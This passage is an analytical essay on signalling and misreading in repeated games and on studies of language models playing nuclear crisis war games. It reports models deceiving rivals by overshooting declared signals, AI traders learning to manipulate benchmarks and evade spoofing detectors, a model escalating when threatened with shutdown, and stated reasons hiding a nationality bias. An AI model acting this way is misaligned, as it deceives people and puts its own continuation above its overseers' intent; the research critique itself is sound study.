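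In Clifton's first model, dislike of unfairness accounts for 0.15 of the 0.20 threshold and concern for future games accounts for 0.05. In the second, these figures are reversed. Both models predict the same response to every offer, so observing more games would not change the proposer's belief in either model.

The proposer then meets the responder in a game that both know will be the last. Neither has future games to consider, so the responder will accept anything above 0.15 if the first model is right and anything above 0.05 if the second is. A proposer who is 90 per cent sure of the second model expects about 0.855 of the pot from an offer just above 0.05, since it would keep 0.95 with a probability of 0.9. A safe offer just above 0.15 would leave it 0.85, so it makes the low offer. If the first model is correct, the responder refuses and both get nothing.

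Clifton admits to choosing a prior for this example that favours the wrong model. A proposer who thought the two models equally likely would make the safe offer and reach a deal. An agent can therefore cope with models it cannot tell apart if it considers them all and acts cautiously when their predictions differ. This may take a lot of computation when there are many models.

In the radar case, the sender may have struck lightly in five earlier incidents because it preferred restraint or because its landing ships were under repair. Both explanations fit all five incidents, but they lead to different predictions about what the sender will do once the ships return to service. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem with powerful AI, which could make a country so much less constrained by others that they could infer little about its future conduct from its present conduct.

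Clifton thinks the problem is worse between adversaries than when a machine studies human preferences. Each side has to model what the other believes about it, and perhaps what the other believes about those beliefs, so more models might fit. An adversary may also choose its actions to keep the explanations hard to tell apart. For example, a side that strikes lightly only because it is weak has every reason to behave like one that is strong and restrained.

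### Secrets and mutual inspection

Better reasoning does not remove the incentive to keep secrets. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why rational states fight when war is costly and some settlement should leave both sides better off. One common answer is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not.

Suppose two agents bargain over waters worth 100. To avoid a fight, a resolved opponent would give up at most 50 and an irresolute one at most 80. The agent making the demand would lose 20 by fighting, and it correctly believes its opponent is 80 per cent likely to be irresolute. A demand for 50 always succeeds. A demand for 80 brings an average of 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 20, or 60, so the agent demands 80 and has to fight one time in five, even though neither side has reasoned badly. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general advances in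 AI may not solve such problems, because they come from incentives rather than a lack of ability.

AI agents can also learn to deceive when it helps them achieve their goals. Hammond and colleagues report that an agent trained to maximise profit learned to mislead other traders by manipulating a financial benchmark. In another study, researchers adapted a deceptive trading tactic called spoofing to evade increasingly capable detectors, but the tactic became less effective as the detectors it evaded improved. Similarly, a sender trying to hide an invasion from a more capable agent may have to leave more of its forces at home, which would give the receiver some protection.

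A state will sometimes reveal its secrets voluntarily. Suppose states can prove their strength on a scale from 1 to 5. A state at 5 gains by proving it. Silence then implies a strength of 4 or less, so a state at 4 proves its strength too, and so on down until only the weakest has no reason to do so. This process stops if proof helps the opponent prepare, which is why the strong states in Slantchev's model sometimes hide their strength.

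Conditional disclosure might avoid that difficulty. DiGiovanni and Clifton, whose work Hammond and colleagues summarise, showed that agents can reach better outcomes when they can reveal private information with a guarantee that doing so will not leave them worse off. For example, the sender's agent might release its orders for the coming week only to a program that could report whether they included an invasion and nothing else. DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that AI systems might find this easier than people do because other machines can read their code.

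A government could let the receiver inspect its AI agent's code, which it could not do with a general's brain. But the receiver would have to establish that the code it inspected was the code in use. Modern AI systems also consist largely of enormous lists of numbers, from which it is hard to tell what they would do in an unfamiliar crisis. The receiver could instead run a copy of the agent through thousands of invented crises, including ones in which low stakes and trained reluctance would lead to different actions. That would solve much of Clifton's problem. But the receiver would also learn how severe an attack it could make without the agent retaliating, so a cautious government would probably refuse to supply the copy.

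A rival that inspects an agent also learns little about the people in charge of it. Patell and Guest list writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for AI systems as one way to show restraint. Even if a rival read such a specification and believed it, a later government could rewrite it. A software update can also change an agent in less time than it takes to replace a cabinet through an election.

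### One misread act in a repeated game

Agents that cannot read each other's intentions may still be able to limit the damage from a misreading. Researchers have studied this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

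Suppose two navies play tit-for-tat, and each month they either patrol peacefully or attack. In January both patrol peacefully, but the first navy's agent mistakes the other's patrol for an attack. In February the first navy retaliates while the second patrols. In March the second retaliates while the first copies the second's February patrol. They then take turns attacking forever, and each averages 2.5 points a month instead of 3. If errors keep occurring, the long-run average falls to 2.25, the same as for two players who choose at random.

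Suppose each navy forgives an apparent attack with probability 1/3. The misread patrol then leads to a retaliation with probability 2/3, that retaliation leads to another with probability 2/3, and so on. The average number of retaliations is 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + ..., which adds up to 2. If each navy forgave only one apparent attack in ten, the average would be 9.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested two ways of stopping such echoes. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates 10 per cent of the time when it would otherwise defect. If contrite tit-for-tat defects by accident and the other player retaliates, it does not retaliate in turn. They played both against the 63 strategies from Axelrod's earlier computer tournament, with a 1 per cent chance that any move would be reversed.

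According to the reprint in Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the generous version scored higher than all 63, and the contrite version beat all but five. Wu and Axelrod then ran a simulation in which successful strategies became more common with each generation. After 2,000 generations, contrite tit-for-tat made up 97 per cent of the population. Contrition corrects only a player's own errors, so it works best when most other players also correct theirs.

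These were errors of execution, and a player has to know it made one to be contrite. If the sender accidentally kills a repair crew at the radar station, it can accept retaliation without striking back. If its strike is misread, the sender has no such reason for contrition because it did exactly what it intended, though generosity works in both cases.

An opponent can exploit forgiveness. Against a navy that forgives with probability *q*, an opponent that attacks every other month gets 5 points for each attack and an average of 3*q* in the following month. With these payoffs, its average of (5 + 3*q*) ÷ 2 exceeds the 3 points it would get from steady peace if *q* is more than one-third, so a navy that forgives more often than that gives its opponent a reason to attack.

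Axelrod saw such exploitation at a conference in 1988, when he invited an American and a Soviet security specialist to play nine rounds in front of an audience. Each move had a one-in-six chance of being switched to its opposite, and neither player could tell whether the other's moves were intentional. The American, Catherine Kelleher, defected six times. Her opponent, Sergei Blagovolin, thought most of these defections were accidents because he expected Americans, especially women, to be cooperative. She had expected him to think so and had defected deliberately. She won by 25 points to 15. Axelrod calculated that if both had played tit-for-tat and been contrite about their own accidents, she would have scored 27 and he would have scored 22.

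An agent that counted its opponent's defections would have been harder to fool. A player who always meant to cooperate would defect by accident six or more times in nine moves in only about one game in 900. In *Accident or Intention*, Au and Nau developed a method for a program to judge whether an unexpected move was a mistake. But one unexpected move is much weaker evidence than six, and a patient opponent could behave well for years before making one deliberate attack that looked like an accident.

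How much forgiveness is wise depends on the other players. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the 63 original strategies from the surviving code. When they added a 1 per cent error rate, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit-for-tat lost its lead. The new winner cooperated 61 per cent of the time, slightly less than average. Knight and colleagues did not add a generous strategy to that run, so the result does not contradict Wu and Axelrod. They also note that the original entrants might have designed their programs differently if they had known about the errors.

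One of those programs, by Otto Borufsen, finished ahead of tit-for-tat when there were errors. It normally behaves much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of alternating retaliation, and every 25 turns it checks how often its opponent has cooperated. This combines some forgiveness with the record-keeping that Blagovolin lacked. But Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer*, found that even tit-for-tat's original success depended on the tournament's design, its payoffs and its measure of success. A developer who uses such tournaments to set an agent's forgiveness rate is assuming that real crises have similar payoffs and give the agent many rounds to recover from a mistake.

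## What language models did when they played rival states

The programs in those tournaments chose between two moves. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can play something closer to a real crisis because it can choose from a long list of actions, declare its intentions and write out its reasons. Researchers can then compare the intent behind one side's action with the other side's interpretation of it.

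Researchers studied machines in crises before they had language models to test. In 2020 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which describes a war game about a conflict in East Asia. People made the decisions, but they commanded forces that could act partly on their own, and the speed of those forces led to unintended escalation. Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation.

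In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues had language models play rival states. In each simulation, one model ran eight invented nations, which chose daily from 27 actions for two weeks. All five models escalated, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Both studies mainly measured aggression, which doesn't prove that a model misread its rival, because it may have read the rival correctly and acted aggressively in order to win.

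### Payne's tournament

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, ran games in which language models led two invented nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne recorded what each side expected as well as what it did.

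Each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its rival's credibility and its own skill at forecasting. It then predicted the rival's next action. Finally, it declared what it would do, which was its signal, and privately chose an action, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could react to the other's current move. From the second turn on, each saw a record of its rival's signals and actions over the last five turns. Major betrayals stayed in the record longer.

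The actions formed an escalation ladder of 30 rungs, from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The program gave each rung a value but showed the models only its description. All-out conventional war was worth 100, the first use of a tactical nuclear weapon (one meant for military targets near the fighting) 450, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. A side won outright if its lead in territory reached 5 points. Otherwise, the side that was ahead when time ran out won. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

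Leaving aside the games against copies, Claude won eight of its 12 games, GPT-5.2 six and Gemini four.

### When restraint looked like weakness

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models. It usually signalled restraint and acted accordingly. But it also issued 241 conditional threats across the tournament, compared with Claude's 34, and seldom backed them with action. Claude described its rival as "systematic bluffers" who had twice hinted at nuclear force and then done less. In one losing game, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude was probably "interpreting restraint as weakness", but it remained restrained.

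Under deadlines, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games. Its average action rose from 78 to 200 on the ladder, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of those games. Its rivals did not predict the change. In one game, Claude led by 3.98 points with one turn left before the deadline. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat without following through, and that its rival's resolve "may be cracking". It forecast a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities unless Claude surrendered, and won outright.

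Gemini twice underestimated how far GPT-5.2 would escalate. In one game, it predicted that GPT-5.2 would be deterred by Gemini's larger arsenal and use only conventional forces, just before GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes. In the other, it wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for an all-out attack, but still predicted only another threat.

These failed forecasts are the best evidence in the study that one model mistook another's restraint for a lack of resolve. Both sides had been told the deadline, so Claude and Gemini could have considered how a losing player would act with no next turn to wait for. They could not learn this from the player's earlier restraint, for the same reason that the responder's record in Clifton's ultimatum game could not show how he would play the last round.

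Payne goes further and argues that GPT-5.2 "weaponized" its reputation for restraint. The evidence for this is weak. In the game Payne uses to illustrate it, GPT-5.2 signaled a campaign of several nuclear strikes on the decisive turn and chose that same action. Its reasoning in the passages Payne quotes is about running out of time, with no mention of a trap.

The deadline may not explain the whole change either. The deadline games also had more frightening stories, in which the rival was about to launch its missiles or overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges this, but adds that GPT-5.2 had stayed restrained in the missile scenario when the program did not enforce a deadline. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which used other models, including GPT-5, provides some independent support for a deadline effect. In its repeated game between states that each feel threatened by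 the other's precautions, both sides escalated at once more often when the end point was known.

### Overshooting and accidents

GPT-5.2 also misread Claude, whose actions often went further than its signals. At low levels of the escalation ladder, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones exceeded them. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, quotes Claude's private explanation of one such action. Claude expected its rival to count on further restraint and wrote that escalating "exploits that miscalculation".

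GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's overshooting to "poor self-calibration", meaning that Claude either did not foresee how others would interpret its choices or could not control its own escalation. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 valued consistency and did not consider that another model might exceed its signals on purpose. People tend to make the opposite mistake and see accidents as deliberate.

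GPT-5.2 was wrong about Claude, but a side could lose control in this game. Whenever a side chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising it by one to three rungs. The chance apparently depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the affected side learned that the escalation was an accident, while its rival saw only a more aggressive act.

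The program caused 46 such accidents, in 18 of the 21 games. Payne's prompts invited the affected model to consider telling its rival about the accident, but none did. The models wrote about what the rival might infer. In one game, Claude expressed concern that an accident had revealed its reluctance to escalate deliberately. GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident had opened a "madman" window, in which its rival might believe it was unpredictable. Gemini planned to use the same impression to secure its gains. Their silence may have been sensible, since a state that had escalated on purpose could also have claimed an accident, so a wary rival would have discounted the claim.

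Payne finds that the models took their rivals' accidents as deliberate aggression. He calls this a textbook case of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's acts by their character and neglect their circumstances. But blaming character was often a good inference. Suppose a rival deliberately goes further than it signalled on 65 of every 100 nuclear-level turns, roughly as Claude did, and accidents make it do so on a tenth of the other 35. It will overshoot 68.5 times on average, and only 3.5 of those overshoots, about 5 per cent, will be purely accidental. If the rival deliberately overshoots on only 5 turns in 100, at the same accident rate, about two-thirds of its overshoots will be accidents, and blaming character will usually be wrong.

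One of Payne's two examples resembles the first case. Gemini wrote that Claude had exceeded its stated intentions in four of the last five turns. Even if each turn had a 15 per cent chance of an accident, accidents alone would produce four or more overshoots in five turns only about once in 450 tries. Gemini was almost certainly right that Claude tended to overshoot on purpose, although it was wrong about the turn that really was an accident.

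Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks were also accidents. In one game it chose a final warning, one rung below all-out war, and the program raised it by one rung. In the other it chose strikes on military targets, which it called "strictly limited", and the program raised them by three rungs. The study's main text explains this, but according to four of its notes, GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. A reader who saw only the notes would mistake an accident for a decision, as would a rival who saw only the strike. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

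Payne counts both accidents when reporting how often GPT-5.2 reached all-out war. If the counts for lower rungs also include accidents, some of the nuclear use in the study may have been accidental too.

### What the rules rewarded

The open-ended games are weaker evidence that the models misread GPT-5.2, because the scoring penalized restraint. Each turn, the side on the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two. Suppose one side stays at nuclear signalling (125) while the other keeps using tactical nuclear weapons (450), and this gap is worth half a point of territory a turn. The restrained side will lose outright in ten turns even if its rival understands it perfectly.

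Claude correctly predicted in those games that it could escalate further and GPT-5.2 would not follow, so this was not a misreading. Calling GPT-5.2 weak was a fair description of how it would play. GPT-5.2 may have prioritized avoiding a nuclear war over winning, but the scoring did not reward that.

In 21 games, no model chose any of the ladder's eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", and the rules also help to explain it. The mildest option the models chose was a return to the starting positions, which they chose 45 times. Every step below that would have widened the gap and lost the player more territory. Escalation did have drawbacks, since nuclear exchanges wore down both sides' forces and the game ended in mutual destruction if both chose all-out war on the same turn. But a player that conceded something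 gained no trust, trade or peace in return.

Another rule encouraged the first use of nuclear weapons. A threat to destroy cities normally stood at 850 or 950 on the ladder, but the program scored it as 350 until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. This gave a player a reason to want that first use, because its gravest threats would then count in full. The models may not have had the exact values, but they could track the changes in territory.

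Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists escalation through adjudication as one way that war games with language models can go wrong. Adjudication means deciding what the players' moves lead to. Payne's program did this with arithmetic that favoured whichever side escalated further. In the game by Rivera and colleagues, a language model wrote the daily account of the results of the nations' actions, so any bias in that model could have influenced the nations' choices the next day.

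The problem with Payne's treatment of signals is that each side saw its rival's signal only on the following turn, together with the action it was supposed to announce, so the signal could not deceive or reassure anyone about that action in advance. Signals could still affect trust on later turns, and conditional threats could still influence what a rival did next. Rivals de-escalated after 27 per cent of those threats. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* varied communication among other conditions and found that it made mutual first strikes less common.

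Claude's apparent switch from honesty to deception may partly result from the spacing of the ladder. Payne counted a signal as matching if it was within 50 points of the action, so a model that announced a diplomatic protest (3) and sent troops across the border (50) was scored as matching. Between the forward deployment of nuclear weapons (175) and the final warning (950), neighbouring rungs are at least 75 points apart, so a difference of one rung counted as a mismatch. Claude's private reasoning is better evidence than these scores that the switch was partly deliberate.

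The same spacing affects what the forecast errors mean. GPT-5.2's predictions were off by 97 points on average, which could be the difference between a protest and all-out conventional war, or less than one rung near the top of the ladder. Its predictions were also an average of 43 points lower than its rivals' actions. Accidents could only raise actions, so if Payne compared the forecasts with the final results, even perfect predictions of what rivals intended would have been slightly too low on average.

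### What the models had read about each other

The briefings gave the models a negative view of the rival leader from the start. One state's briefing described the other's leader as erratic and prone to dramatic gestures, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. The second state's briefing warned that its rival's young leader was obsessed with credibility and could be dangerous when challenged. In the scenario about alliances, both sides read that backing down "will be interpreted as strategic weakness", so a model that then interpreted restraint as weakness was following its instructions.

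Payne writes that the models' characterisations of one another "emerged organically". For example, GPT-5.2 described Gemini's leadership as given to erratic, dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk, which repeats the briefing almost word for word. Gemini's boast that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool also echoes the profile of the leader it was playing. Claude wrote something very similar when it played the same leader.

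Payne responds to the objection that historical roles produced these results by pointing out that each model played both states and kept its own style. This is a good explanation of why the models differed from one another, but it does not show that they misread each other, because the study never gave the same model friendly, neutral and hostile descriptions of the same rival. Without that comparison, an alarming forecast could be a mistake or a reasonable conclusion from an alarming briefing.

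The headline figure of 95 per cent is given for two different results. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that 95 per cent of games involved nuclear threats, but also quotes Payne as saying that 95 per cent involved tactical nuclear use. The study reports both results. It also reports that individual models used tactical weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of their games. These figures are lower because a game counts towards the 95 per cent if either side uses tactical weapons.

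### Changing the goal

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that escalation comes from the goals a game sets. They had language models play out a crisis between two nuclear states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, the two sides made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they instructed Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models launched nuclear weapons.

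They ran each version only a few times, and they stress that they cannot say why their results differ from Payne's. The free choice of aims, the free choice of moves, or both may have mattered. Their results are still evidence against the view that language models cannot recognise or offer restraint. The same models used force once one of them had a reason to win, and a receiver that fought back against Red had not necessarily misunderstood Red's actions.

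Goals cannot be the whole explanation, because models with the same goal behave differently. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a game. Touchent told them that the leadership expected to win and that a nuclear launch would bring victory without retaliation. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the language and on who was ahead. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model than the Claude in Payne's tournament, launched in 90 per cent of the English runs when its side was losing, but never when it was level or ahead.

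Models rarely chose nuclear use when they had no rival to defeat. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 76 crises. In each crisis, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose among five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The table compares GPT-5.2's behaviour in the three studies.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it used nuclear weapons |
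|---|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended | A rival, with territory at stake for up to 40 turns | In 17 per cent of its games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A rival, with territory at stake for up to 20 turns | In all of its games |
| Touchent | One decision, an order to win and no risk of retaliation | In 93 to 100 per cent of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation, with no score | In under 2 per cent of answers |

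A rate per game can't be compared with a rate per answer, because a player with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. Even so, these figures give little sign that GPT-5.2 was equally aggressive in different settings.

The benchmark also shows why an observer might have trouble reading a model's intentions. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use at least once and something milder at least once. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 47 and 21 per cent. If a government acted on the first answer it received, its rival might look for a strategy behind a choice that the model could have made differently if asked again.

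The models' answers also depended on which state they were advising. In otherwise identical crises, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in an average of 31 per cent of their answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, since the two countries have different doctrines. They had no human answers for comparison, so the benchmark cannot show whether experts would have varied as much.

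### Simple ways to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the 2024 game with a small model from the French company Mistral. They first lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, from 1 to almost zero. This cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. They then restored the temperature and asked the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting, which cut the score by 57 per cent. Asking it to think about balancing its aims against unwanted reactions cut the score by 28 per cent.

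In a fourth change, which bears more directly on misreading, Elbaum and Panter added about 50 words of advice from research on escalation, including warnings that adversaries might misinterpret actions and see offensive capabilities as threatening. This general advice lowered the average score by only 8 per cent. A request to consider de-escalating, which is close to an instruction to de-escalate, lowered it much more.

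They tested one weak model, with ten runs for each setting, and did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A lower score also does not mean better understanding, because a model told to think about de-escalation may reply mildly to a limited strike while still taking it for the start of an invasion. Such a model would probably also have lost in Payne's tournament.

### Newer models and the reasons they give

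*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test of late-2026 models in which Claude, GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi each faced a minor naval incident with no casualties. They could respond with a diplomatic protest or with sanctions and mobilisation, which carried a 10 per cent risk of war. All five chose the protest every time. Fitoussi then told each model that parliament would shut it down if it de-escalated again. Grok escalated in 299 cases out of 300, while the others almost never did. Grok's choice had nothing to do with the adversary's intentions, so an observer who saw only the escalation could easily have mistaken it for alarm.

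Another of these tests raises doubts about using a model's written reasons as evidence of its beliefs, as Payne often does. Fitoussi asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 of its own civilians and kill 1,000 of the enemy's. The model struck 10 times out of 12 when it played the United States against China, but never when only the two countries' names were exchanged. It cited proportionality and the laws of war in its explanations and did not mention nationality, so nobody could have found the cause by reading them. The effect was weaker in a smaller Claude model and absent in a larger one, and these are a blogger's experiments with a few dozen runs.

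### Whether models see malice

A model might be slow to recognise hostile intent. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) studied how models explain a whistleblower's behaviour at work. In the main scenario, a physician discovers a colleague billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. Google's Gemma 4 12B, the model they examined most closely, rated the physician's wish to harm the colleague 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did on a six-point scale. Four newer Claude models also rated it lower than people did.

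The difference was greater when the model answered in its own words. In a similar story about an insurance company, people mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues in roughly 9 to 16 per cent of their answers, and Gemma did so in at most 1 per cent. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a wish in 55 to 93 per cent of its answers. Adding a sentence about moving an armchair had little effect.

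Reporting fraud is admirable and firing a missile is not, so models may judge an attacker less generously. If the pattern does carry over, a model without a briefing might infer less malice from a limited strike than a minister would, but a model that had read about an old grievance might infer a lot. Who wrote the briefing would then matter more than how the model interprets a strike without one. This is consistent with Payne's tournament, where every player began with a warning about its rival, but nobody has tested it there.

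### An experiment that would isolate misreading

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying whether it chooses from a menu and whether the game gives it a goal. These runs would help show where escalation comes from. To find out whether models misread limited force, a researcher would also have to know the sender's real intentions, show every receiver the same strike, and vary only what the receivers believed beforehand.

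The sender could be a simple program of one of the three types in the radar example. Its type would determine what it did next, so the researcher would know the right answer. Every receiver would read the same account of the gunboats and the radar strike. One group would read that 60 per cent of such senders had been restrained, another that 60 per cent had been irresolute, and a third that 60 per cent had been preparing an attack. All three groups would also read how often each type replied with a strike of this size.

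Each receiver would give a probability for each type before and after the strike. If the rates matched those in the radar example, the third group should give a slightly lower probability of an attack after the strike. A receiver that gave a higher one would be making an error, perhaps by counting its initial estimate twice. In another version, the researcher would ask the receivers to estimate the rates themselves, so that different assumptions about how attackers begin would not count as errors.

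The receivers would state their beliefs before choosing a reply, and they would score points for accurate forecasts but not for territory. This would help the researcher distinguish a model that understood the strike and retaliated anyway from one that retaliated because it expected an invasion. The researcher could also replace the percentages with adjectives, such as "cautious" or "erratic", to see how much a single word in a briefing changes how the receivers interpret the strike. In some runs, the strike could accidentally kill a repair crew, with or without an explanation from the sender.

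The experiment would be inexpensive, and a thousand runs would estimate the share of yes answers to a yes-or-no question to within about three percentage points, more precisely than any experiment on politicians realistically could. But every run would share the model's biases. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which repeated weighing won't reveal. The researcher would therefore need to test models from several developers, and people reading the same briefings, before concluding that models misread force more or less often than governments do.

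Once the receivers' usual responses were known, a second model could replace the program as sender, with secret instructions to show both resolve and restraint. It would choose the target, the size of the strike and the accompanying message. If receivers from the sender's developer interpreted these signals more accurately than other receivers did, that would be evidence that shared training helps. It would be equally useful to find that the sender rated its signals as perfectly clear when hardly any receiver had interpreted them correctly.
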